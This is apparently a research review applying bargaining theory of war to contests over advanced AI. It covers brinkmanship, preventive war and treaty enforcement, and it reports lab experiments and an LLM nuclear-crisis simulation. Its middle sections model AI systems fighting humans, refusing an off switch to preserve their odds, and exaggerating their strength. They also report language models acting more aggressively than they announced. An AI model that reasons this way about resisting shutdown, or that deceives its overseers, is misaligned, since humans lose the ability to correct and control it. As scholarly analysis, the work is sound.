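A wider range of acceptable divisions helps when the stake can only be split into large pieces. If two sides are dividing three equally valuable islands and each insists on at least 40% of the total value, they can't agree, because one side would get at most one island, a third of the value. If fighting carries a 30% risk of ruin, each side will accept as little as 28%, so one can take two islands and the other one.

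A more destructive conflict also makes agreement more likely when leaders like risk. If each leader values a share x at x², an even split is worth 0.25 to each, and war is worth 0.4(1 − q). They prefer the split once q is above 0.375.

But if one side must get everything, a wider bargaining range is not enough to secure agreement, because the loser of a coin toss still gains by fighting whenever d is below 1. Fighting is worth 0.28 to the loser if q is 0.3, and still worth 0.04 if q is 0.9.

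This changes if fighting puts something beyond the stake at risk. Let K be the value, relative to the stake, of everything else the loser has and would lose in joint ruin. With an even chance of winning, it will accept the result if

K ≥ 0.4(1 − q)/q.

If war carries a 10% risk of ruin, a government will accept losing the draw only if its other possessions are worth at least 3.6 times the stake. With a 30% risk, they need to be worth only 0.93 times the stake. A government might therefore accept losing a draw for a distant province because a war could destroy its cities. It has less reason to accept losing control of a dominant AI system if it thinks the winner will be able to take everything else as well.

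### Competing in risk

If an all-out war would harm both sides far more than winning the stake would benefit them, neither would deliberately start one over it. Each knows this about the other, so a threat to start one is hard to believe. Schelling's answer was the "threat that leaves something to chance", or brinkmanship. A state can take a step after which events might get out of control, and wait for its rival to back down. Schelling wrote in 1966 that a main consequence of limited war is "to raise the risk of larger war", and that this may be a reason to fight a limited war (quoted in Schram 2025, *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*).

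The risk a state will accept depends on what it could gain and what it already has. Suppose it would have possessions worth 1 if it conceded, 1 + θ if its rival conceded, and nothing after a disaster. If its rival were certain to concede unless disaster struck first, the state would accept a risk of disaster of up to θ/(1 + θ). When the stake, θ, is a quarter of what the state already has, it would accept up to a 20% risk of losing everything.

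In the escalation model of Sorokin and Winter, making each step towards the brink more dangerous does not change the chance of peace. Both sides plan to concede earlier, by exactly enough to leave the total risk of disaster unchanged. In the earlier example where each side knows its own benefit exactly, the chance of a peaceful end stays at about 87% however dangerous each step is. Barry Nalebuff obtained a similar result in 1986.

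A worse disaster does make agreement more likely in this model. If disaster is twice as bad relative to conceding, that chance rises to about 93%, by our calculation using Sorokin and Winter's formula and our own numbers. A larger prize still lowers the chance, and Sorokin and Winter put it at only 53% when the benefit from prevailing can be up to ten times what a side keeps by conceding.

In the single-demand game, a higher risk q prevented war because the risk was a fixed part of any war. In brinkmanship, the rivals choose how long to run the risk, so they can offset a change in it. Warnings that a contest over AI is becoming more dangerous might therefore make each side stop sooner without making the contest safer overall.

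### Small wars in the shadow of large ones

Most models of brinkmanship give military strength almost no role. In *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (2015), Powell adds a trade-off in which using more of its military power makes a state more likely to win a limited conflict but also makes uncontrolled escalation more likely. He finds that a challenger uses less power when the defender is more likely to have the greater resolve.

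He also finds that a sharper trade-off makes highly violent conflict less likely and lower-level conflict more likely. This is his version of the stability–instability paradox, in which the danger that discourages large wars allows small ones.

For example, suppose a state has possessions worth 1. A large attack would gain it another 0.3, and a small seizure of land would gain it 0.05 with a 2% risk of ruin. If the large attack carries a 10% risk of ruin, it is worth 0.9 × 1.3 = 1.17, and the state prefers it to the seizure, which is worth 0.98 × 1.05 = 1.03. If the large attack carries a 30% risk, it is worth only 0.91, less than doing nothing, so the state chooses the small seizure. Its victim, which also has possessions worth 1, would accept at most a 5% risk of ruin to avoid losing 0.05, so it will give up the land if resisting is riskier than that.

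A wide bargaining range contains many divisions that neither side would fight a war to change, so it does little to protect any one of them. In the running example, if A and B each hold half the stake, A can seize another 0.1 before B would rather fight. A 30% risk of ruin raises that to 0.22. Covert sabotage of a rival's AI projects could follow this pattern if each attack is too small for the victim to risk a nuclear war over it.

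Nuclear-armed states seem to press each other in this way. Matthew Kroenig, quoted in *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019), calls the nuclear crisis "the primary arena in which nuclear-armed states settle important international disputes." *Threading the Needle* (2025) argues that a state can coerce a nuclear-armed rival in a crisis if, among other things, it has a conventional military option that can succeed without crossing the escalation thresholds it wants to respect. More precise weapons or better cyber tools may give a state more options of this kind.

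The paradox does not mean that conflicts which do break out will always stay limited. Schram models a defender that chooses how strong a conventional force to build, a challenger that decides whether to act, and a defender that then either gives way or fights. Once fighting starts, it may end in victory for one side or in an accidental nuclear exchange. Evenly matched armies take longer to settle the matter, which leaves more time for accidents. If the defender's chance of winning is p, the probability of a nuclear exchange is

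n / (n + α/[p(1 − p)]),

where n measures how prone the conflict is to nuclear accidents and α how quickly conventional fighting ends. If n and α are equal, the probability is 20% between equal armies and about 8% when one side has a 90% chance of winning. (The values are ours.)

A state that fears nuclear escalation may use more force to finish the war quickly. Schram thinks this helps explain why the Soviet Union crushed the Hungarian Revolution in 1956 instead of acting with restraint, and why India acted decisively in Kashmir in 2019.

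Nuclear risk can also make it harder to defend an ally, because it discourages the defender from responding as well as the challenger from attacking. Suppose a nuclear exchange would cost the defender three times what the disputed territory is worth, with n and α still equal and no other costs of fighting. The defender would need about a 67% chance of winning before it was willing to fight, so it would give way if the two sides were evenly matched. Without the nuclear risk, it would fight at any odds. Schram uses this effect to explain why the Eisenhower administration struggled to replace large conventional forces with nuclear weapons, and finds that greater nuclear instability can make deterrence fail more often.

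These results depend on the assumption that longer wars are more dangerous. Schram notes that a larger opening attack, or faster decisions, might instead raise the risk of nuclear use. If so, a state that tried to avoid nuclear use by winning quickly could make it more likely.

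## Do the same obstacles arise when AI systems are parties?

So far, states and firms have done the bargaining, and AI has been one of the things they bargain over. If AI systems become parties themselves, the bargaining range will still depend only on what each side expects from conflict, but the obstacles to a deal may change. Humans and AI systems have no history of fighting or of keeping agreements with each other, while two AI systems might be able to inspect each other more closely than any two governments can.

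### Humans and AI systems

Goldstein considers AI systems that have goals in conflict with human goals, can plan around what others will do, and are about as powerful as humans. He leaves out much weaker systems because they pose little threat, and much stronger ones because they would have no need to bargain with people. If human states held the systems he considers without rights, those systems could fight something like a civil war, even without a government of their own.

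He expects the two sides to disagree about who would win. A model's test scores cannot be converted into its odds of victory. There has been no earlier war of this kind to learn from, much of the fighting might take place on computer networks, and biological weapons may not harm a machine. Developers cannot look up a system's plans in its code, because the plans emerge from training, and systems often behave unexpectedly in situations unlike those they were tested in.

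Goldstein accepts that two equally ignorant sides can still agree on the odds, but he gives further reasons to expect disagreement. An AI may analyse the same data differently from a human government. People who think of AI systems as obedient tools may also refuse to believe they could lose. In the running example, a government certain of victory values war at 0.8, while an AI that gives itself an even chance values it at 0.4, and no division gives both that much. A deal becomes possible only if the government puts its own chance below 75%. (The calculation is ours.)

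Human overconfidence seems the stronger of these two reasons. A government that knew an AI had a better forecasting record should move towards the AI's estimate, as Aumann's result suggests. But the AI would then have a reason to exaggerate its own strength, and the government would have few ways to check the claim.

### Bargaining over an off switch

Goldstein also expects AI systems to grow stronger as developers use more data and computing power, sometimes in sudden jumps, and even faster if AI systems start improving AI systems. Humans would then resemble a declining state that fears the terms it will have to accept later. The two sides might also be bargaining over power itself, which would be new.

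Suppose, using our own numbers, that the winner of a conflict between humans and an AI would get 0.8 of what is at stake, because fighting would destroy the rest. Humans ask the AI to accept an off switch, which would cut its chance of winning from 50% to 10%. If it accepted, humans could expect 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 from fighting, so they would insist on at least that much and leave the AI with 0.28 at most. The AI can expect 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 from fighting today, so if it is patient it will refuse. Humans face the same problem if they let an AI improve itself.

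Goldstein sees no obvious compromise here, because even a limited right to self-improvement would shift power to some extent. But a limited shift need not cause a war. In the running example, humans could accept a rise of up to 0.25 in the AI's chance of winning if they kept everything saved by avoiding conflict. Goldstein cites Fearon's finding that rivals can reach bargains during gradual shifts in power, and one of his remedies is to limit how fast AI capabilities grow. However, developers would have to foresee sudden jumps in capabilities to prevent them.

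### Keeping a war limited

Even if humans and AI systems both wanted to limit a war, they might not know where to stop. Schelling argued that enemies rely on focal points, options so obvious that each side expects the other to choose them. Coastlines, borders and the line between conventional and nuclear weapons have all been focal points. Such limits work best when both sides have similar things to lose, since each spares the other's cities partly to protect its own. Goldstein points out that AI systems may have no cities or civilians, and that their data centres may be inside human cities.

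He illustrates the problem with a game in which each side chooses limited or total war:

| | The other side fights a limited war | The other side fights a total war |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff from limited war | 0.4 | 0 |
| Payoff from total war | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Goldstein calls this a commitment problem, but unlike in the earlier ones, neither side gains by breaking an agreement it expects the other to keep. The difficulty is creating that expectation. With these payoffs, a side does better by showing restraint only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same.

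To make such expectations easier, Goldstein suggests giving AI systems a territory, perhaps in Antarctica, and separating civilian AI from military AI. He also revives Leo Szilard's 1955 idea of a published "price list", which might match each human city to a computing cluster. He presents these as ways to make war less likely. Limits would make a war less terrible, but they could also make one more likely by narrowing the bargaining range. If both sides expect a total war, each can get only 0.1 from fighting, and the range runs from 0.1 to 0.9. If both expect a limited war, each can get 0.4, and the range shrinks to between 0.4 and 0.6.

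He also suggests building AI systems on many different designs so that they find it hard to act together. This would make them a weaker enemy, but also a worse negotiating partner, because nobody could make a promise on behalf of all of them.

### Would legal rights make promises to AI systems credible?

AI systems would also need a reason to trust humans. A company might promise to pay an AI for its work, but if the AI cannot own anything or go to court, the company can take the money back. Goldstein proposes giving AI systems property and contract rights so that they can trade with humans and both sides have more to lose from war. He refers to *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), which he wrote with Peter Salib, for further discussion.

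An obvious objection is that humans write the laws and could repeal these rights whenever they liked. One reply is that repeal would end the trade. Suppose trade with AI systems is worth 1 a year to humans, and confiscating everything the systems own would bring in 5 once. If humans value next year's benefit at 90% of this year's, the future trade is worth 9, so they do better to respect the rights. (The objection, the reply and the numbers are ours.)

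The reply works only while humans need the AI systems' cooperation. If humans could force the systems to do the same work, or replace them with more obedient ones, they would lose little by repealing the systems' legal rights. The AI systems would have to obey the courts only until they became strong enough to ignore them. Legal rights therefore look most useful when neither side can easily do without the other.

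### Programs that can read each other

Two AI systems might find it easier to reach agreement with each other. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) includes commitment among the abilities that AI research could improve, and suggests that secure hardware and cryptography could help. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) examines how well agents could cooperate if they could show each other how they work and bind themselves to their promises.

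They start from an idea that Moshe Tennenholtz published in 2004. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each side 3 and mutual sabotage gives each 1. Suppose that each side, instead of choosing directly, submits a program that can read the other's program. If both submit a program that cooperates with an exact copy of itself and sabotages otherwise, both cooperate and get 3. A side that submits anything else meets sabotage and gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to change its program.

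This removes the commitment problem, but it doesn't yet deal with secrets. DiGiovanni and Clifton show that a side may keep a secret even when it can prove what it knows, if the proof would also give an enemy useful information. In their example, a country can prove how strong its army is only by letting in inspectors, who will also discover its weak point. Without that risk, secrets might soon come out, because a strong side would want to show its strength and others would take silence as a sign of weakness.

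In the earlier example, only A knows whether its AI gives it a 50% or a 90% chance of winning, and B does best to offer 0.4, which a strong A rejects. If a strong A could prove its strength by letting B inspect its systems, B would also learn which of two sites to sabotage. B would gain 0.05 and A would lose 0.15 if B hit the right site, but B would lose 0.1 if it hit the wrong one. Without an inspection, B wouldn't sabotage either site, because it would lose on average by guessing. After an inspection, B would offer A 0.8 and then sabotage the right site, leaving A with 0.65. A strong A can get 0.8 from war, so it refuses the inspection and fights.

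DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution lets each side commit to revealing its secret only if the other side has made a suitable commitment. A's program lets B inspect A's systems only if B's program is bound to leave the weak point alone and to offer 0.9 if A is strong or 0.42 if A is weak.

| | Average payoff without the conditional deal | Payoff with it |
|---|---|---|
| A, if strong | 0.80 | 0.90 |
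| A, if weak | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| B, on average | 0.30 | 0.34 |

Everyone gains, and there is no war. The numbers are our own. If A is weak, it still has a reason to pretend to be strong. Fey and Ramsay found that, because of this incentive, some disputes have no procedure that guarantees peace. Here A can't pretend, because the disclosure can be verified.

In general, agents with these abilities can reach any feasible outcome, including any efficient one, that gives each agent at least what it could secure if the others tried to punish it while keeping their own information private. DiGiovanni and Clifton present this result as an upper limit on cooperation and note that current systems lack the required abilities.

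*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that revealing a commitment strategy or source code may be impractical, and warns that different agents may carry out their commitments in incompatible ways. Modern AI adds another difficulty, because a rival could read every number in a trained model and still not know what the model would do. The rival would also need proof that the model it had inspected was the one in control.

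### Committing too early

The ability to make binding commitments can cause conflict. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, argue that highly capable AI systems might still fight when another outcome would leave all of them better off. They add that a conflict may be costly for humans without being costly for the AI systems that fight it. In the bargaining model, two systems that did not value human lives would not count those lives among their costs of war, which could make their bargaining range very narrow.

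Capable systems can miss a deal by making incompatible commitments. In the running example, both sides might bind themselves to accept no less than 0.59. Each would like to commit first, and if both commit before seeing what the other has done, neither can back down.

Suppose each side must either commit to a fixed demand or stay flexible, without knowing the other's choice. Two flexible sides split the stake evenly. If nothing marks out one side as the one that should give way, each will commit with a probability that leaves the other indifferent between its options:

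| Share demanded | Chance that each side commits | Chance of conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 50% | 25% |
| 0.59 | 90% | 81% |

The larger demand is more dangerous because staying flexible offers so little protection. A flexible side that meets a committed rival gets 0.41, barely more than it would get from conflict. (The calculation is ours.)

Conditional commitments could help, since each side could promise to be fair to any rival that made the same promise. But the two sides may have different ideas of fairness. If A has a 70% chance of winning, A might insist on a matching share of 0.70, while B insists on Nash's division, which gives A 0.66 and B 0.34. Both rules are reasonable and produce divisions inside the bargaining range, but two systems bound to them in advance would fight, because their demands add up to 1.04. Dafoe and colleagues also caution that some of the abilities that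 help agents cooperate are closely related to those that help them coerce.

### Language models in a simulated nuclear crisis

Current AI systems are a long way from the ideal agents in these models. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes a simulation in which three language models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move and announced an intention. They then acted at the same time, and their actions did not have to match their announcements. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally an accident made an action more aggressive than the one the model had chosen, and only that model was told it was an accident.

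| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions that matched the announcement | 72–75% | 72–75% | 50% |
| Games with explicit reasoning about commitment | 85% | 62% | 71% |
| Games in which it reached tactical nuclear use | 86% | 64% | 79% |
| Games won without a deadline | 100% | 0% | 25% |
| Games won with a deadline | 33% | 75% | 38% |

The announcements were cheap talk, but a model could build a reputation over many turns, and Fearon allowed reputation as an exception to his result about such talk. Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time at low levels of escalation. At middle levels, 70% of its actions were more aggressive than it had announced. Threats seldom worked. Opponents de-escalated only 25% of the time after nuclear-level actions, and no model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

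Payne suggests that credibility can speed up a conflict, because two copies of Claude that rated each other as highly credible reached the nuclear level by turn 4 and finished their game by turn 7. But two copies of GPT-5.2 with similarly high ratings played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. With one game for each model, it is hard to tell how much credibility affected either result.

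The rules also encouraged escalation, because the side that took the more aggressive action generally gained territory. Whatever one side gained the other lost, so peace created no surplus to share. A model was sometimes told that its opportunity might not come again, and one of the two leaders had a reputation for being unpredictable. A refusal to concede under these conditions is weak evidence of how a model would respond to a deal that benefited both sides.

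Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few to establish all the findings firmly, and that newer models would soon replace the ones he tested. A deployed system would also have different instructions and tools, and perhaps a person who had to approve its decisions. GPT-5.2's results show how much the setting can matter. It won none of its games against other models without a deadline and three quarters of those with one, although the scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways.

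### An AI that enforces treaties

Humans might also use AI to enforce agreements among themselves. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that AGI could make institutions far more stable than any in the past. Foreign intervention, ageing and death have all ended earlier institutions or changed their aims. Finnveden and colleagues think AGI-based institutions could preserve a detailed set of goals and competently pursue it for millions, and plausibly trillions, of years.

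"AGI and Lock-in" divides the enforcer's task into preserving information, executing intentions and preventing disruption. An AI enforcing a treaty would have to keep the terms intact, apply them as the signatories intended in cases nobody foresaw, and stop anyone from disabling it. Such an enforcer could hold a rising state to its promises even after the leaders who made them were gone.

The signatories have to trust an AI enforcer before the shift in power, because a good record built afterwards would come too late to influence the weakening side's decision whether to attack. In the running example, A's chance of winning is about to rise to 0.8, and B can expect 0.4 of the stake per period from attacking now and 0.36 from waiting. Suppose an enforcer that works would guarantee B half of the stake. A patient B will then wait only if it thinks the enforcer has at least a 29% chance of working.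 If A is about to gain a decisive advantage and would otherwise leave B with nothing, that threshold rises to 80%. (These calculations are ours.)

A's reason to accept the enforcer also lasts only as long as B can still attack. Once A is stronger, it would rather have no enforcer, so the two sides would have to install the enforcer early, when it has little or no track record. They would have to check that neither side had built a hidden loyalty into it, which is at least as hard as verifying any other AI project. Tests under calm conditions might not be enough, given how differently GPT-5.2 behaved under a deadline.

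To restrain a state with a decisive advantage, an enforcer would need even more power than that state. B would no longer have to trust A, but both would have to trust the enforcer, and neither could correct the enforcer if they had written the treaty badly. For a moderate shift in power, a much weaker enforcer might be enough. If A has promised an even split in the running example, the enforcer would only have to make A lose more by breaking that promise than the 0.14 a period it could gain by fighting, perhaps by controlling a deposit of chips like the one described earlier.

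## How well do these explanations survive evidence and objections?

Historians rarely know what each government would have accepted to avoid a war, or how strong it expected its rival to become. Some researchers therefore pay volunteers to play the bargaining games in a laboratory, where the experimenter sets the odds and the costs. Others use historical data to estimate which states could have expected to decline, and check whether those states were more likely to start wars.

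### Shifting power in the laboratory

Quek (2015), in *Rationalist Experiments on War*, tested private information and commitment problems with the same approach. The commitment problem sharply increased conflict, but private information made no significant difference when power was about to shift. That supports Powell's emphasis on commitment, but it doesn't show that private information is harmless, because players who expected to grow weaker already had a strong reason to fight and private information may have had little further effect. Quek also found that Japan's decisions on the eve of the Pacific War agreed with the laboratory result. One case can show that leaders sometimes reason this way, but not how often.

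*The Dark Side of the Future* (Tingley 2011) tested a surprising implication of Fearon's model of preventive war. Repeated dealings usually help people cooperate, but a side that expects to grow weaker has more to fear from a long future than from a short one. In Tingley's game, A offered B a share of a resource worth 1 in each round, and B could accept or fight. A had a 30% chance of winning a fight in the first round and a 70% chance in any later one. Fighting cost each player 0.2, and the winner took the whole resource until the game ended. After each round, a computer continued the game with a fixed probability, which serves as the discount factor δ.

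With δ at 0.7, B expects about 2.13 from fighting at once. Waiting is worth at most 1.56, even if A hands over everything in the first round, so B should fight regardless of the offer. With δ at 0.3, fighting is worth only 0.8, while waiting is worth up to 1.07. A should then offer 0.73, and B should accept.

Tingley recruited 36 students for each version, and every student played the full set of games twice.

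| First offers that B rejected | δ = 0.7 | δ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Model's prediction | 100% | 0% |
| First set of games | 54% | 55% |
| Second set | 63% | 51% |
| Second set, offers of at least 0.7 only | 61% | 35% |

The overall difference in the second set is weak evidence, since chance alone would produce a gap that large about 8% of the time. Pooling both sets shrinks the gap to 58% versus 53%, which is not significant. But many rejections in the shorter game were sensible responses to low offers. Even in the second set, A offered only 0.63 on average, less than B could expect from fighting. Among the roughly three quarters of offers worth at least 0.7, the gap is large and unlikely to be due to chance. McBride and Skaperdas (2009), in *Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future*, used a different model and also found that people chose risky conflict more often as the future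 became more important.

### Costs, promises and conversation

*Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022) reports a larger experiment with 470 students in Nanjing. Two players divided 10 tokens and then another 10, with the rising player making both offers. If the declining player fought at the first stage, it had an 80% chance of winning all 20 tokens, and each side paid 5. Fighting was therefore worth 0.8 × 20 − 5 = 11 tokens. By the second stage, its chance of winning fell to 30%, so the rising player could safely offer it nothing more. Waiting was worth at most the 10 tokens from the first stage, so the declining player should have fought.

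The other versions each changed one feature of this game:

| Version | Model's prediction | Declining player fought at the first stage |
|---|---|---|
| Basic game | War | 57% |
| Initial chance of winning is 70%, not 80% | Peace | 41% |
| Rising player must keep its promise | Peace | 44% |
| Fighting costs 9 tokens | Peace | 27% |
| Fighting costs 1 token | War | 72% |
| Players chat before each game | War | 29% |
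| Same two players in every game | War | 37% |

Changes to the odds, the costs and the power to commit all moved behaviour in the direction the model predicts, but none produced the sharp switch it predicts between war and peace. Cost had the clearest effect. When fighting cost 9 tokens and the rising player offered all 10 at the first stage, only 8% of declining players fought. Under the model, an offer of 7 should have been enough, but the declining players held out for an equal split of the 20 tokens, and the rising players learned to offer it.

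The ability to make binding promises helped less than one might expect, partly because players used it badly. In 42% of cases, the rising player promised less than the 11 tokens its rival could expect from fighting. About 60% of those offers led to war, compared with 32% of offers worth at least 11 tokens. An enforcement mechanism like those proposed for AI would have the same limit, since it can make a rising state keep its promise but cannot ensure that the state promises enough.

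The result for conversation is harder to reconcile with the theory. Rising players announced what they planned to offer later, and these non-binding announcements had no detectable effect, as Fearon's argument about cheap talk would suggest. Yet two minutes of free conversation halved the rate of war. Abbink and colleagues found that players used the conversation to coordinate on an equal split, either 10 tokens at the first stage and none at the second, or 5 at each. They doubt that conversation worked by making the announced plans more believable. But a player who accepts 5 tokens now and expects 5 more later relies on the other's goodwill, so some kind of trust seems to have been involved.

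Two members of the team have since registered a plan for a further experiment, *Economic Integration, Sanctions, and Preventive War* (Dong and Huang, 2026). In the proposed game, closer economic ties enlarge the prize but also speed up the shift in power, and the declining side can use sanctions to slow that shift. The results would bear directly on Liu and Wen's argument that trade barriers can postpone a preventive war.

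### Measuring a shift before it happens

Outside the laboratory, it is hard to measure what leaders expected. A state's rise may have surprised everyone, and a shift in power that nobody foresaw cannot have motivated a preventive war. In *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015), Bell and Johnson therefore built a statistical model to forecast states' future power. They used the forecasts to estimate a state's future chance of winning a war against another state, then compared these estimates with the record of who attacked whom. When a state's expected chance of winning rose, the other state became more likely to start a war against it.

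This is the most direct historical support for the preventive-war argument, but the forecasts are the researchers' own. If a government exaggerated its rival's prospects, the model's forecast would understate the shift its leaders expected. *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (2015) shows that a slow but persistent shift can also lead to war, sometimes only after a delay. A test that counts only wars soon after a forecast shift could miss such cases.

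Governments are also unsure of their forecasts, and this may prevent some wars. *Peaceful Uncertainty* models states that have to estimate future shifts from past and present capabilities. It finds that commitment problems still cause war, but that models in which states know the coming shift predict too much of it. The running example gives a sense of why. B attacks if it is certain that A's chance of winning will rise from 0.5 to 0.8, because waiting would leave it with 0.36 instead of the 0.4 it expects from war. If there is some chance that the shift will not happen, and B would then keep 0.6, a patient B should attack only if it thinks the shift is more than 83% likely. (The calculation is ours.)

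Uncertainty makes war more likely if a state can choose whether to grow stronger and hide its choice. Debs and Monteiro (2014) argue in *Known Unknowns* that most large, rapid shifts in power come from military investments, not from economic growth. Their evidence is a formal model, not a statistical test. In the model, if everyone could see the investment, the threat of a preventive attack would deter it and there would be peace. If a state might be able to hide the investment, it may be tempted to present its rivals with finished weapons. The rivals know this, so they may attack without conclusive proof that it is arming.

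Suppose, again using our own numbers, that a rival's new weapons would harm a state five times as much as a preventive war would. The state then does better to attack whenever it thinks a hidden programme is more than 20% likely. If the war would do it less harm, even weaker evidence would be enough to make attacking the better choice. If the state attacks at exactly 20%, and that estimate is right, four out of five attacks will hit a country that has no programme.

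### The dispute over Iraq

Debs and Monteiro use their model to argue that a strictly rationalist account is enough to explain the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, which many people blame on misperception and irrational behaviour by Saddam Hussein and the Bush administration. An Iraqi weapons programme would have taken time to change the balance of power, which gave the United States time to attack first. On this account, the absence of weapons does not show that American leaders were irrational, because a rational government that cannot rule out a hidden programme will sometimes attack a country that has none.

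In *Two Cheers for Bargaining Theory*, the political scientist David Lake (2010) argues that bargaining theory explains only part of the Iraq War. In his view, private information was not an important obstacle to agreement, and the failures of information arose because Washington and Baghdad deluded themselves. He adds that the theory ignores domestic interest groups and the cost of governing a country after defeating it, both of which contributed to the war. He concludes that the study of war needs a new behavioural theory.

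The objection about neglected governance costs is the easiest of these to fit into the model. Suppose each side in the running example has a war cost of 0.1, but A overlooks the cost of occupation and counts only 0.02. A will refuse any share below 0.48 instead of 0.4. B would still concede up to 0.6, so A's mistake narrows the bargaining range but doesn't close it, and something else must explain why the two sides didn't agree on one of the remaining deals.

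Self-delusion is a more serious challenge to the rationalist account, which holds only if evidence could have changed American suspicions. Debs and Monteiro's model fits a government that would have called off the invasion after reassuring inspections, but not one that would have explained away any reassuring report, even if both gave the same reason for war.

An article in Washington Monthly raises another difficulty. If the United States wanted to stop a weapons programme, it could have bombed a few nuclear facilities for much less than it cost to occupy the country for nearly a decade. The article adds that the plan from the outset was to occupy and democratise Iraq. One possible answer is that bombing would only have delayed a programme, while a new government might have ended it for good. But that explains the removal of Saddam Hussein better than the effort to build a democracy.

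In his response, Lake calls the model an important addition to bargaining theory. But he does not think a rational model is necessarily the right one for the Iraq War just because it predicts preventive war. Debs and Monteiro, in *What Caused the Iraq War?*, say they share many views with Lake. Despite his criticism, Lake did not abandon the wider theory. In *Paradigm Shift*, Lake and Wan (2025) describe a change of paradigm, from seeing wars as fought for victory to seeing war as a failure of bargaining.

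### Can the theory explain any war after the fact?

Fearon conceded that secrets and the temptation to bluff are always present, so a historian can find them before a peaceful settlement as easily as before a war. If the theory fits both outcomes equally well, it doesn't explain why some disputes lead to war and others are settled peacefully.

Fearon answers that one must specify how a mechanism prevents a deal before testing when it does so. This is a good defence of his article, but it leaves the testing to others. The later studies ran tests that could have counted against the theory. Bell and Johnson could have found that states facing decline were no more likely to attack, and Abbink and colleagues could have found that costs made no difference.

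Gartzke's *War Is in the Error Term* raises a related objection that is harder to answer. It argues that rationalist explanations imply substantial limits on what anyone can know about the causes of war. In the earlier game where only B knows its cost of fighting, A demands 0.65 and B fights if its cost is below 0.15. A researcher who knows everything A knew can say only that war had a 37.5% chance. If the researcher could have observed B's cost beforehand, A could probably have observed it too, and would have made an offer that B accepted. So the difference between the wars and the peaceful settlements must be something outsiders could not see in time.

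This makes the theory hard to test on a single war, but researchers can still test it on many. In the same game, doubling A's cost lowers the chance of war from 37.5% to 25%, and researchers could look for that difference across many disputes. The objection applies less to preventive war, because a shift in power can cause war even when both sides see it coming. That may be one reason researchers have directly tested preventive war more often than secrets about resolve.

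### Leaders who misjudge

Another objection is that real leaders are proud, frightened or badly informed, so a theory of rational leaders doesn't apply to them. Fearon agrees that irrationality matters, but thinks we can tell how much only after working out what rational leaders would do. Under the earlier condition for mutual optimism, for example, if war costs each side 0.1, two leaders who each overestimate their chances by 5 percentage points should still be able to settle, while two who each overestimate by 15 cannot.

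Working out what a rational state would do can also reveal a weakness in a rationalist explanation. In our earlier example, A's AI gives it either a 50% or a 90% chance of winning. If a strong A always stands firm in a crisis and a weak A does so half the time, B should treat firmness as evidence of strength. B should raise its estimate that A is strong from one half to two thirds, and its estimate of A's chance of winning from 70% to about 77%. Yet Fearon knew of no clear case of leaders reasoning this way.

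Secrets about military strength may rarely matter, or leaders may fail to draw the obvious conclusion from a rival's behaviour. If leaders do fail in this way, bounded rationality, the limits on what people can work out from the evidence they have, explains more of the disagreement than private information does.

Experiments have also found systematic departures from self-interest. Abbink's players rejected profitable offers that they apparently considered unfair, and the earlier surveys on sacred values found that offering money could make a deal less acceptable. Such preferences can be consistent, so they don't necessarily make people irrational. But a negotiator who calculates the bargaining range only from military odds and material costs may make an offer that the other side finds insulting.

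### When the people who decide do not pay

Fearon's model treats each state as a single actor that bears the full cost of its wars. Fearon says in a footnote that "rational unitary-actor explanations" would be a more accurate name for his subject.

If leaders avoid most of the cost of war, the bargaining range narrows. In the running example, suppose A's leaders receive the same proportion of the gains as before but count only a tenth of the costs. The cost they count falls from 0.1 to 0.01, so the least they will accept rises from 0.4 to 0.49. B will still concede up to 0.6, so shielding leaders from the costs of war does not by itself rule out a deal.

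A deal can disappear altogether if war gives the leaders something that peace would take away. Powell models a ruling faction that fights to keep its hold on power. To see how this can happen, suppose the faction gets half of whatever A gets while it rules and a quarter if it loses office. Peace would bring its domestic opponents to power, while war would keep it in place. (These numbers are ours.)

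| | Ruling faction | Domestic opponents | State A as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peace with an even split | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.50 |
| War | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.40 |

The faction prefers war even though its country does worse. B cannot solve the problem by conceding more. The faction gets a quarter of A's share in peace, so A would need 0.8 of the stake for the faction to do as well as it does in war, and B would rather fight than give up more than 0.6. The faction's opponents could compensate it, since they gain 0.175 from peace and the faction loses only 0.075. But once in office they would have no reason to do so, so a commitment problem inside one of the two states causes the war between them.

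The same could happen with AI. The head of a company might expect to lose his position if his firm agreed to slow down, and a government might expect to lose an election if it accepted second place. Either could reject a deal that would benefit the firm's owners or the country. Much of the damage from a reckless race or a campaign of sabotage would fall on people who have no say in it, and that damage widens the bargaining range only if the decision-makers care about it. Joint ruin is different because it would reach the decision-makers too, although they may believe they can control or escape the danger.

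Domestic commitment problems may be easier to solve than international ones, because courts can enforce promises within a country. A company's board could guarantee its chief executive's pay and position after an agreement, and liability laws could make firms pay for harm to outsiders. These remedies would restrain a government less if it controlled the courts.

### From territory and regimes to AI

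No state has fought a war over advanced AI, so any evidence has to come from other disputes. That evidence is thinnest for large and rapid economic shifts, where AI might matter most. Monteiro and Debs (2018) note in *An Economic Theory of War* that such shifts, though usually blamed for preventive wars, are exceedingly rare. Bell and Johnson's result supports the idea that expected decline makes war more likely, but it does not show how governments would respond to a rival that seemed likely to gain a decisive advantage within a few years.

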